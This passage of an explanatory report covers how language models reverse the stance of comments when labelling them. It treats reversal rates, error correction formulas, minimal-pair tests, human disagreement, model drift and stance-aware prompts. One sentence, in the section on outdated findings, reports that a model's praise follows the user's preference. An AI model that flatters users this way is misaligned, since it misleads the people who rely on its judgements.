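Tone can also make a neutral report look like support, as *POLITISKY24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study labelled the stance of about 8,000 users of the social network Bluesky towards Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election. Users often had hundreds of posts, so for each user and candidate an embedding model first picked the five posts closest to a statement of support and the five closest to a statement of opposition. A language model then classified the user's stance from these ten posts as Favor, Against or Neither, and gave a reason.

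To select the language model, the researchers had three experts label 446 users by hand. DeepSeek-V3 did best, agreeing with the experts in 81.2 per cent of cases. It was right for 91.4 per cent of the users the experts had labelled Against, 75.7 per cent of those labelled Favor and 66.8 per cent of those labelled Neither. It therefore labelled at most 8.6 per cent of the opponents Favor.

The most common confusion was between neutrality and support. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 19.2 per cent of the Neither users as Favor, typically when a user had quoted a candidate or shared good news about a campaign without adding an opinion. The equivalent in a course survey would be "The lecturer told us that groups always produce better work", which is positive about group work but doesn't give the student's own view. Under the experts' guidelines, sharing news without a personal opinion counts as Neither.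 The prompt defined Neither only as taking no stance or having a balance of posts on both sides, so it may have caused some of these errors.

The researchers also assigned a cause to each of the roughly 170 cases where the model and the experts disagreed. Faulty reasoning by the model, particularly about sarcasm and irony, accounted for 32.9 per cent, although the prompt had warned that users might be sarcastic. In another 24.6 per cent, the posts allowed more than one reasonable reading. In 21.0 per cent, the ten selected posts were not good enough to determine the stance. In some of the remaining cases, the model overlooked clear evidence in the posts or did not know that a blue heart next to a wave signals support for the Democrats.

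A university that labels one comment at a time does not have to select posts, so it would avoid the third of these causes. Faulty reasoning and ambiguity would make up a larger share of its errors, and a better model can reduce only the errors from faulty reasoning. In the researchers' example of ambiguity, a user who planned to vote for Harris wrote "I hate Harris" and added that her government would be easier to deal with than Trump's. DeepSeek-V3 chose Favor because of the planned vote, and the experts chose Neither. Favor would have been right if the target had been "voting for Harris", and Against would have been the best answer if it had been Harris as a person.

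## Measuring how often the stance is reversed

The overall agreement between DeepSeek-V3 and the experts in PolitiSky24 doesn't show how many opponents of a candidate the model mislabelled as supporters. A model can have high overall accuracy and still recognise complaints poorly, which makes its count of complaints unreliable.

### How accuracy hides the error

Suppose a model correctly labels 1,000 student comments as being about cooperation. Students praise the cooperation in 800 of them and criticise it in 200. The model reverses the stance of 30 per cent of the critical comments and 2 per cent of the positive ones.

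| True stance | Labelled praise | Labelled criticism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Criticism | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 844 | 156 | 1,000 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Each row holds the comments with one true stance, and each column holds the comments the model gave one label. The model was right on 784 + 140 = 924 comments, so its accuracy is 92.4 per cent.

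For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.156 = 0.706, and

kappa = (0.924 − 0.706) / (1 − 0.706) = 0.74

*Using Artificial Intelligence Methods*, a study of social media posts about cytomegalovirus, counted any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement. A university could report both figures and seem careful, yet its chart would show criticism in 15.6 per cent of comments when students expressed it in 20 per cent, and it would count 60 students who complained as satisfied.

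Accuracy looks good because four fifths of the comments are praise, which the model classifies well. A model that labelled every comment as praise would be 80 per cent accurate, although its kappa would be zero.

The reversal rate avoids this problem because it treats each stance separately:

reversal rate of criticism = criticism labelled praise / all criticism with the right topic = 60 / 200 = 30%

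reversal rate of praise = praise labelled criticism / all praise with the right topic = 16 / 800 = 2%

Across all the comments, the model reverses the stance of 7.6 per cent, but this average does not represent either group. The rates leave out comments with the wrong topic, which need a separate error rate, because if the model files a complaint about a silent group under Workload, the stance it assigns is towards the workload.

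Many software packages print recall, the share of a class that the model labels correctly. In the example it is 70 per cent for criticism and 98 per cent for praise. When the model has only two labels, the reversal rate is 100 per cent minus the recall. With a third label, "neither", the reversal rate can be lower, because labelling a critical comment "neither" reduces recall without reversing the stance. Suppose a second model labels 120 of the 200 critical comments correctly, 70 as neither and 10 as praise. Its recall for criticism is 60 per cent, but its reversal rate is 5 per cent. Both models undercount the complaints, but the first labels 60 critical comments as praise, compared with 10 for the second.

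Models with similar accuracy can make quite different errors. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tested three models on sorting sentences into factual statements, the writer's opinion and mixtures of the two. Luna agreed with the human labels on 66.8 per cent of sentences, Claude Sonnet 5 on 71.1 per cent and Qwen3-32B on 62.7 per cent. All three did fairly well on factual sentences, but their errors on opinions and mixtures differed substantially.

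Sometimes the minimum amount of error can be calculated from the totals alone. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures*, one person labelled 118 of the 1,299 comments negative and another labelled 141, while Claude labelled 93 and ChatGPT 296. Even if all of Claude's 93 were right, it found at most 79 per cent of the comments the first person labelled negative and 66 per cent of those the second did. Even if ChatGPT found all of them, it also labelled negative at least 15 per cent of the comments the first person didn't, and 13 per cent of those the second didn't. Some of those were probably neutral, so these limits don't show how many were reversals.

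### Correcting the reported share

If a project knows its model's error rates, it can correct the total. Let p be the true share of criticism, q the share that the model reports, s the share of criticism that it recognises, and f the share of praise that it misreads as criticism. The reported criticism consists of recognised criticism and misread praise:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

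p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade texts. In the example, q is 0.156, s is 0.70 and f is 0.02, so p = 0.136 / 0.68 = 0.20, the true share. The correction fixes the total but leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a dean who opens the file to read the criticism won't find the 60 complaints that were misread as praise.

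The errors also make differences between courses look smaller. With these rates, the first equation becomes q = 0.02 + 0.68 × p. A course with 10 per cent criticism appears to have 8.8 per cent, and a course with 40 per cent appears to have 29.2, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to about 20. Likewise, if a department halves its complaints, the measured drop will be smaller than the real one.

When criticism is rare, the model overstates it instead of understating it. If only 20 of 1,000 comments are critical, the model recognises 14 of them and misreads about 20 of the 980 comments of praise as critical. It therefore labels about 3.4 per cent of the comments as critical instead of 2 per cent, and most of those are praise. With these error rates, the model overstates any share of criticism below 6.25 per cent and understates any share above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content*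 (2026) gives a more extreme case. If one item in a thousand breaks a platform's rules, a model that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand produces about as many false detections as real ones.

The correction can make a large difference. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs of four kinds of vulnerability in 2,977 incident logs from British police. It then simulated the effect of the model's errors, based on cases that people had reviewed. The adjustment lowered the estimated share of logs showing each kind, because the model had flagged too many.

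The formula fails in several situations, most obviously when s equals f. The model then labels praise as criticism at the same rate as it correctly labels criticism, so its output contains no information about the true share, and the formula divides by zero.

A small difference between s and f is nearly as bad. Suppose a weak model recognises 30 per cent of criticism and misreads 10 per cent of praise. If 20 per cent of the comments are critical, it labels 14 per cent as critical. The corrected share is then 6 per cent if the project estimates f at 13 per cent instead of 10, and 30 per cent if it estimates f at 7 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the difference between s and f is small.

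The corrected share can also be negative, if q is smaller than f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94, so s was 0.871 and f was 0.032. The paper therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever the model reported that less than 3.2 per cent of pairs were similar.

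A correction formula cannot recover missed cases when the model reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the conversations of automated shopping and payment agents for defects and caught roughly a fifth of them. In one batch it reported no defects, so the number it had missed could not be calculated. It is also a mistake to combine rates measured over different units. The study measured the one-fifth rate over types of defect, but the formula requires a rate per conversation turn, so the study presents its corrected shares as rough illustrations. A university would make the same mistake if it measured s per student and q per comment.

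The most common problem is probably the sample used to measure s and f, which must resemble the full collection. If the checkers choose clear, well-written comments, the model will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. Even a random sample leaves uncertainty. In the example, about 50 of 250 randomly chosen comments will be critical. If the model recognises 35 of them, s is 0.70 and the corrected share is 20 per cent. Another sample could well have given 30 or 40, and the corrected share would then be 23.4 or 17.4 per cent.

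Checking only the comments that the model labelled as criticism is worse. A checker who does this finds that 140 of the 156 are labelled correctly, concludes that the label is 90 per cent reliable, and never sees the 60 complaints that the model misread.

A better plan is to check a random sample of the comments given each label. Out of 100 comments labelled criticism, about 90 will be criticism, and out of 100 labelled praise, about 7 will be criticism. The estimated share of criticism is 0.156 × 0.90 + 0.844 × 0.07, or 20 per cent. This calculation doesn't divide by s − f, so it can't fail in the same way, but it depends heavily on whether the checker happens to find 7 misread complaints among the comments labelled praise or only 4.

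*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers a method that starts from the human labels. In its simplest form, it takes the share of criticism that people found in a random sample, adds the model's share for the whole collection, and subtracts the model's share for the sample. If people find 22 per cent in the sample, and the model reports 17 per cent there and 15.6 per cent overall, the estimate is 22 + 15.6 − 17 = 20.6 per cent. The human sample has to come from the collection being measured. A project could reuse s and f from last year's survey, but only if the model makes the same errors on this year's comments.

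### Minimal pairs

The reversal rate measures how often a model gets the stance wrong, but it doesn't show which wording causes the error. A random sample may contain too few critical comments with "hardly" to measure that word's effect. A minimal pair isolates the effect, because the two comments differ only in the feature being tested.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that uses three kinds of test to evaluate language software. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and checks that the label stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the label in a particular way. The last two don't need human labels, because they compare the model's answers before and after the change.

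*Multilingual CheckList* (2022) describes the original negation test, in which researchers fill a template such as "This is not a great aircraft" with different adjectives. If the adjective is positive, the model must label the sentence negative or neutral. If the adjective is negative, the label must be positive or neutral. The failure rate is the percentage of sentences the model labels wrongly. Allowing "neutral" is sensible, since an aircraft that is not great may still be acceptable.

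*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies paired tests to models that classify from instructions and examples in the prompt. The NevIR passages and the questions about the capital of Spain in the study by Yoon and colleagues also come in pairs that differ in a negation, but they test search and question answering. A project will usually have to write its own pairs for the stance labels in its codebook. The invented pairs below are for the label Cooperation.

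| Feature | First comment | Second comment | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | "My group worked together." | "My group did not work together." | praise, criticism |
| "hardly" | "Everyone answered messages." | "Hardly anyone answered messages." | praise, criticism |
| Small amount | "Participation in my group was high." | "Participation in my group was low." | praise, criticism |
| Praise with a negation | "I have complaints about my group." | "I have no complaints about my group." | criticism, praise |
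| Double negation | "I can't say that anyone helped." | "I can't say that nobody helped." | criticism, praise or neither |
| Irrelevant detail | "Hardly anyone came on Monday." | "Hardly anyone came on Thursday." | criticism, criticism |

A model that treats every negation as a complaint passes the first two pairs and fails the fourth. The last pair checks whether the label changes for no reason, since such changes would make failures on the other pairs hard to interpret.

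The best way to build test pairs is to take ten or so clear student comments for each label and change as few words as possible to reverse the stance. The analyst should also make pairs from comments without negation, such as "We all wrote the report" and "I wrote the whole report". Two people who don't know the intended answers should then label every comment, because some edits produce sentences that nobody would write or that can be read in two ways. If they disagree about a comment, its pair is a poor test.

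The model should receive each comment as it would in the real project, with the same prompt and the same number of comments per request. The two comments in a pair should go in separate requests, because a model that sees both may infer what is being tested. A pair passes only if both labels are correct, as in NevIR.

A model that passes every pair in a set as small as 60 might still fail up to 5 per cent of similar pairs, because a model with that failure rate would pass 60 in a row about one time in twenty. If the analyst rewrites the prompt until every pair passes, the result is a poor guide to how the model will handle new comments, so the analyst should keep half of the pairs unused until the prompt is final.

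The failure rate on pairs also does not estimate the reversal rate. Analysts choose the pairs to cover difficult wording evenly, but students use some difficult wordings more often than others. If a model fails a third of the pairs with "hardly" and "hardly" occurs in one complaint in fifty, fixing those failures will barely change the totals. Pairs are better suited to comparing prompts and models, and to finding out what to fix.

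### Where people disagree

Everything so far assumes that we know each comment's true stance. In practice we rely on human labels, and people agree much less about stance than about topic.

Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, asked five crowd workers to label Canadian tweets about COVID-19 measures. The workers chose the topic of 443 tweets, and for 801 they judged whether the writer supported the measures, opposed them or was neutral. The paper calls this second judgement sentiment, but this report calls it stance. Kappa among the workers for topic was 0.91 for vaccination, 0.89 for mask-wearing and 0.81 for social distancing, but it was only 0.44 for stance. Trained people don't necessarily agree more. The paper cites a Croatian study in which six experts labelled the sentiment of COVID-19 tweets and reached kappas between 0.33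 and 0.62.

Errors in the reference labels can make a good model look bad. In the example with 1,000 comments, suppose the human coders wrongly label 24 comments of praise as criticism and 20 critical comments as praise. They now have 204 comments labelled as criticism, 24 of which are really praise. A model that made no mistakes would label those 24 as praise and appear to reverse 12 per cent of the criticism.

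Denis-Robichaud and colleagues therefore treated the five workers, an older sentiment model and GPT-4o-mini as seven imperfect tests and estimated all their error rates together, instead of taking the human labels as the truth. In a simpler case with two labellers and two labels, if each labeller is wrong one time in ten, independently of the other, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of comments. Conversely, 82 per cent agreement suggests that each labeller is right nine times in ten. With seven labellers, the pattern of agreement is enough to estimate a separate error rate for each. The researchers also allowed for related errors, because labellers may make the same mistake, for instance by reading the same sarcastic tweet literally.

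By this estimate, GPT-4o-mini recognised 63 per cent of the tweets against the measures, while most of the workers recognised 54 to 61 per cent. But it also wrongly labelled 16 per cent of the other tweets as against, while no worker exceeded 6 per cent. If the true share of opposition were 20 per cent, a model with those rates would report about 25 per cent. The model labelled the remaining 37 per cent of opposing tweets as either neutral or supportive, and the estimates don't separate the two, so the reversal rate for opposition was at most 37 per cent. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024.

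Disagreement between experts explains some of a model's apparent errors but not all of them. Rashid (2026) studied Reddit discussions of weight in pregnancy, where writers mix medical information with implied distress. Two experts labelled the sentiment of 200 posts and agreed on 59 per cent (kappa 0.344) before settling their differences. The best of ten models, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.478 against the settled labels on 150 test posts. Its higher kappa doesn't mean that it reads better than the experts, because the settled labels are a steadier standard than either expert's first judgement.

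Gemini-3-Flash made 52 errors, 29 of them on posts the experts had disagreed about. If the experts agreed on 59 per cent of the test posts too, the model was wrong on about 47 per cent of the disputed posts and 26 per cent of the others. A better codebook might reduce the disputes, but the errors on posts where the experts agreed are due to the model.

A second sample of 106 posts shows why s is not enough. Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS each found 56 of the 58 posts that the experts had labelled negative, which makes s 97 per cent. But their F-scores over all the posts were only 63 and 68 out of 100, so most of their errors must have been on the 48 posts that weren't negative. A university could use such a model to collect possible complaints for someone to read, but the number collected would be a poor estimate of the number of actual complaints.

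People can have low agreement and still rarely reverse each other's reading. In *NEPSEE* (2026), two people rated 4,943 Nepali sentences on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. They chose the same point for about half of the sentences, and their kappa was 0.289, but they took opposite sides on only 2.4 per cent. Most of their disagreements were between neutral and mildly positive or mildly negative. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Methods*, ChatGPT disagreed with the majority of four reviewers on 10 of 50 posts, and in 9 of those 10 either ChatGPT or the majority had chosen neutral.

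The same pattern appears for stance in *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets. Three people labelled the stance, sentiment and sarcasm of each tweet separately. All three agreed on the stance of 63 per cent of the tweets, and most disagreements were about whether a tweet was neutral or took a clear stance. These results suggest that human disagreement limits how reliably anyone can separate "neither" from a stance much more than it limits how reliably they can measure reversals. Ambiguous comments are unlikely to explain a reversal rate of 30 per cent, because people rarely read a comment in opposite ways.

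One remedy is to score clear and disputed comments separately. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) does this with 1,354 social media posts. All three labellers agreed on 849 posts, which serve as the main test, and the other 505 test how a model behaves when the sentiment is less explicit. For a course survey, it makes sense to report the reversal rate on undisputed comments alongside the share of comments that are disputed.

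The comparison also works with individual labellers. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5 per cent. The researchers then checked whether their model or each student was closer to the consensus of the other three students. The model was at least as close as the student in 150 of 160 comparisons. With so few statements, this shows only that the model is about as good as one more student.

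Such comparisons become too lenient when people hardly agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human labeller, and it allows a larger margin when the humans disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

Disagreement between models can also help identify difficult comments that a person should read. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed much less with people on texts that people disagreed about, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts.

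### Why old error rates don't carry over

A published error rate describes the model that the researchers tested. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly such results go out of date. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of each effect. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

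By that measure, 44 per cent of the findings had expired, 34 per cent had weakened, 16 per cent persisted and 6 per cent had strengthened. Most had faded or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. For example, a 2023 study found that ChatGPT invented 55 per cent of the references in its literature reviews. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any.

Stance reversals may persist even though other findings have expired. The expired findings were mostly simple failures, such as miscounting letters, while effects involving preferences and judgement lasted longer. Labelling comments resembles judging, reviewing and rating, and three of the ten findings about models in those roles persisted or grew stronger. One that grew stronger is that a model's praise follows the user's preference. An expired finding can also still hold for a particular model, because the verdict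 depends on the trend across all 20 models.

Much of the published evidence comes from models that were already old when the studies appeared. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models. In those from 2026, the median model was 531 days old, and 68.7 per cent tested models that had been out for at least a year. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain exam questions, but took all of its AI answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

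A model may not behave the same way over time, even under the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. He repeated the test three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests. One model, called by the same identifier a year later, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. When providers replaced a model, the successor had the same bias, but its size and form differed. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes.

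Bias towards founders differs from stance reversal but has the same consequence for measurement. A correction that uses s = 0.70 is wrong if the provider has since changed the model and s is now 0.90. In the example, the new model would report 19.6 per cent criticism, and the old correction would raise that to 25.9 per cent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. Repeating it on the same comments takes little work, because the human labels and the minimal pairs stay valid. Only the model has to label the sample again, and s and f can then be recalculated from the new confusion matrix.

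## Prompts that ask for the stance separately

The labelled sample used to measure a model's error rates can also show whether a different prompt lowers them. Rewriting the prompt is usually the first remedy to try, because it needs no training and little new software. In a sentiment-aware prompt, the user asks the model for the writer's tone or position as well as the topic.

### From one question to two

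A minimal prompt for the course survey might read:

> Sort the student's comment into one of these categories: Content, Teacher, Cooperation, Workload. Answer with the category only.

For the running example, "We were put in groups but hardly anyone talked to each other", the model answers Cooperation. A sentiment-aware version could read:

> Read one student's comment about a course and fill in three fields.
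>
> Topic: Content, Teacher, Cooperation or Workload. Choose what the comment is about, regardless of the student's opinion of it.
>
> Evidence: copy the words that show the student's position on the claim for that topic. The claims are "The content was useful", "The teacher taught well", "Students worked together" and "The workload was manageable".
>
> Stance: *for* if the student supports the claim or reports something that makes it true; *against* if the student rejects the claim or reports something that makes it false; *neither* if the comment takes no position on the claim or is too unclear to tell.
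>
> Judge the position, not the tone, because a cheerful comment can be against the claim and a sad one can be for it.

The answer should now be Cooperation, "hardly anyone talked to each other", against.

These definitions resemble those in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 among other models, except that the paper treats a text as neutral if it "merely reports information". That rule might have helped in PolitiSky24, where DeepSeek-V3 often mistook shared news for support. In a course survey, a model following it could label complaints such as "Our group met twice in fourteen weeks" neutral, so the prompt above counts a reported fact as a stance if it bears on the claim.

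Sentiment-aware prompts come in several forms, which a project can combine:

- **An added instruction**, such as "Consider the tone of the comment." With the four original labels this can achieve little, because none of them can express a tone. It needs a second field, or labels that state a direction.
- **Two fields in one answer**, one for topic and one for stance. The model then has to choose between "for" and "against", a choice on which the word "hardly" bears directly.
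- **Two successive calls.** The first asks for the topic and the second asks only about the claim for that topic. Each prompt is shorter, but if the first call files the silent group under Workload, the second asks the wrong question.
- **A quotation** of the words that carry the stance. Software can check that the words occur in the comment, and a person can review them quickly. A model can still quote the right words and misread them.
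- **Step-by-step reasoning**, also known as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
- **Labelled examples**, including awkward ones. "Nobody in my group ever wrote to me, which was bliss" would carry the label *against*, and "We never missed a meeting" the label *for*.

The order of the fields may matter too. A model predicts each word from everything before it, so a quotation can influence the stance only if it comes first. However, *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that, on financial news, models agreed more closely with people when they gave the label before the reasoning. Financial news is very different from course comments, so a project should try both orders on its own sample.

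### Asking for sentiment or for stance

Many prompts just ask for the "sentiment" of a text. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) tested how models interpret that word. He gave three prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B. One asked for the writer's stance, one for the emotional tone, and one for the sentiment without explaining the term.

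The first test used 2,390 tweets about politicians, which people had labelled as support, opposition or no opinion. For all three models, the stance prompt matched the human labels best, followed by the sentiment prompt and then the tone prompt. The stance prompt's advantage was large for the two bigger models, but Llama classified stance poorly with every prompt.

Burnham also compared the models' answers with each other and found that the sentiment labels matched the tone labels much more often than they matched the stance labels. He estimates that a researcher who measures opinion with a sentiment prompt would recover the correct label at most about two thirds of the time, before counting any other errors. Even on a second set of 2,000 tweets that people had labelled for emotional tone, the prompt that asked for tone did slightly better than the one that asked for sentiment.

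Burnham tried only one wording of each prompt, and all three models are now old. But later work supports the advice to name the target and the kind of judgement. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) studied tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 election. For each of 626 tweets by ordinary users, two people scored the stance, from −1 to 1, towards each candidate it mentioned. Of these tweets, 126 mentioned both men.

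The researchers tested four prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The first asked for a sentiment score and named no candidate. The other three named the candidate and asked for a stance score. One asked directly, one included four scored examples, and one used three calls in which the model scored the tweet, explained the score, and then scored the tweet again with that explanation in the prompt. The sentiment prompt did relatively badly, particularly on tweets that mentioned both candidates. A tweet that praises Biden and attacks Trump takes opposite stances on them, so a single score for its tone must be wrong about at least one.

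Word-counting software has the same problem in an extreme form. VADER, which adds up scores for positive and negative words, had a correlation of −0.10 with the human scores for Biden on tweets that named both men, so its scores gave practically no information about the stance. GPT-4o with the direct stance prompt reached a correlation of about 0.78 on the users' tweets.

Griswold and colleagues also fine-tuned the models by continuing their training on 200 labelled tweets per candidate. The fine-tuned models had the highest correlations throughout. With GPT-4o, though, their lead over the prompts with examples or reasoning was often too small to rule out chance, while the gap was clearer for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers concluded that newer models may gain less from fine-tuning. They did not examine sarcastic tweets separately.

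Course comments often name two targets. "The tutor was kind, but our group fell apart after a week" needs one set of fields for Teacher and another for Cooperation, so the prompt should let the model return more than one set.

### Reasoning steps and worked examples

In *MoPrO-SD*, Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning and examples add to a prompt that already names the target and defines each stance. Their basic prompt stated the task, gave general guidelines that covered sarcasm and implied stance, defined favor, against and neutral, and specified the output format. They ran it with five open models on four collections of tweets about politics, guns, COVID-19 measures and vaccines. The table shows the F-scores averaged over the four collections. The last column is for a version in which the model repeatedly rewrote the prompt after studying its errors.

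| Model | Basic prompt | With reasoning | With three examples | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 48.7 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.6 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.7 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.1 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 66.8 |

Across all models and collections, asking models to reason added an average of 5.7 points, and giving them three examples added 5.3. The models that did worst with the basic prompt gained the most. gpt-oss gained nothing from being asked to reason, probably because it reasons before answering anyway. Many current models do the same, so adding "think step by step" to their prompts may change little.

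*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) compares similar techniques on four tasks, using two cheap models from 2024 and 1,000 texts per task. The techniques are giving one example, giving several examples, reasoning with and without a worked example, and taking a majority vote over three rounds of reasoning. The table gives the F-score of a simple prompt, then that of the best alternative.

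| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 91 → 93 (examples) | 85 → 95 (reasoning) |
| German tweets, positive, negative or neutral | 63 → 72 (examples) | 53 → 61 (examples) |
| Sentiment towards a named aspect of a product or restaurant | 83 → 85 (examples) | 81 → 83 (reasoning) |
| Irony in tweets | 73 → 76 (examples) | 41 → 60 (reasoning) |

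The aspect task comes closest to asking for a stance on cooperation, and it showed the smallest gains. Gemini's gain could be due to chance. The small gains are less discouraging than they look, because every prompt for that task has to name the aspect, so even the simple prompt already asked the more precise question.

The effect of reasoning on irony detection depended heavily on the model. With the simple prompt, Gemini called almost every tweet ironic and recognised only 6 per cent of the sincere ones. Reasoning raised that to 38 per cent. But reasoning lowered GPT-4o-mini's F-score by 5 to 11 points, and the majority vote lowered it by 13 to 20. One sincere tweet called it "kind of amazing" that a basketball team had obtained two players for one. GPT-4o-mini labelled this correctly with the simple prompt, but with reasoning it treated the surprise as possible irony and changed its answer.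 Voting doesn't correct this kind of error if the model makes it in every round.

*Enhancing Granular Sentiment Classification with Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Miriyala, Bukkapatnam and Prahallad, 2025) reports the most favourable result for reasoning. It tested GPT-4 on 2,000 app reviews that three people had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The simple prompt asked for a rating of the overall tone. The longer one told the model to list the positive and negative expressions, decide which tone dominated, give a rating and justify it. Accuracy was 84 per cent with the simple prompt and 93 per cent with the longer one.

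Some of this gain may have come from hints in the longer prompt about words such as "buggy", which the researchers had refined while labelling the same reviews. Their error counts are also puzzling. They write that the longer prompt corrected about 64 of 80 errors, but 84 per cent accuracy on 2,000 reviews means 320 errors, so the 80 can only be part of the total. If the longer prompt had corrected the same share, 80 per cent, of all 320 errors, 64 would remain. Since 93 per cent accuracy means 140 errors, it would also have misclassified about 76 reviews that the simple prompt got right.

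Both prompts led to errors on mixed reviews. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 called a review positive because of the "breathtaking" scenery, although the guide was rude. With the longer prompt, it still rated a film with "stunning visuals but poor acting and a confusing plot" as positive, because it gave the visuals too much weight.

A reasoning prompt for stance should have the model find the words about the claim and ignore the rest. It also should not ask the model to decide which tone dominates, because that tone may be about something other than the claim.

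### When reasoning overturns a correct answer

*Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning in 504 configurations. On average, reasoning lowered the F-score by 4.8 points on film reviews with two labels and by 3.6 on product reviews with five, but raised it by 2.0 on texts with 27 emotion labels. In the outputs, reasoning models often looked for small flaws in clearly positive reviews, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the verdict because of them. Models made a similar error with the French reviewers who liked a product but mentioned a defect.

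The average combines two kinds of comparison, and the large losses on film reviews came from comparing separately trained models. Four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse on film reviews than the ordinary models they came from in all eight comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 19.9 points below its base model, DeepSeek-V3, when the prompt contained no examples, but matched it when each had its best number of examples. Switching reasoning on within the same model helped in 9 of 14 comparisons, and the largest loss was 2.2 points.

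Huang and Wang treat the number of labels as a measure of difficulty. That fits stance poorly, because choosing among three labels can still require a lot of inference. For example, "I wrote all four chapters of our group report" contains no judgement, so a model has to infer the stance. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) supports separating inference from label count. In its examples, reasoning helped with sarcasm and implied sentiment, where the wording alone is not enough, but elsewhere it sometimes overturned correct answers. GPT-5.2 used reasoning more reliably than the small model Qwen3-8B, in which misleading words led to errors more easily.

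For a course survey, this suggests using long reasoning only for comments without an explicit judgement, if a project can identify them easily. Adding worked examples is generally safer, because they improved results in most of Huang and Wang's configurations and in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection that Sabbaghan and colleagues tested.

### A rule for each kind of error

Instead of adding general advice, a project can study the comments its model gets wrong and write a rule for each kind. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, automated this method in three steps:

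1. A language model reads all the errors that the current prompt produces on 70 labelled texts. It sorts them into three to seven patterns and suggests a cause and a fix for each.
2. It writes new prompts in four ways: adding fixes for the patterns, merging and shortening rules, softening rules that apply too often, and adding facts from the texts. It then combines and refines the best of them.
3. The software tests up to ten candidates on 30 other labelled texts. It draws 20 random samples from these 30, with repeats allowed, and keeps the prompt that wins most often. This makes it less likely that a prompt wins by luck.

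In the researchers' example on tweet sentiment, 16 errors fall into five patterns. In four cases, the model had read sports news as positive because of words such as "wins", and the suggested rule was to treat factual reports as neutral. Three errors involved sarcasm, and the rule was to label sarcastic criticism negative. Another pattern covered lists such as "top 5 teams", which the human labellers had counted as positive even when stated as fact. Rules like the last one describe these labellers' habits and could mislead a model on other material.

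With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method raised accuracy from 37.6 to 74.8 per cent on the tweets and from 49.0 to 89.4 per cent on ScoNe, a test of inference from sentences with negations. These gains are so large partly because the researchers deliberately started from bad prompts. The one for tweets told the model to lean towards "negative". When they started from a competent prompt, accuracy rose from 65.2 to 74.6 per cent on the tweets and from 66.4 to 91.8 per cent on ScoNe. The result for negation is therefore more impressive, since specific rules removed many errors that a competent prompt had left.

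More rules did not lead to better results. GEPA, an earlier method that works from only a few errors at a time, produced a tweet prompt that was two thirds longer, with separate warnings about negation, emoji, "but" and rhetorical questions. It reached 68.6 per cent from the same bad starting point.

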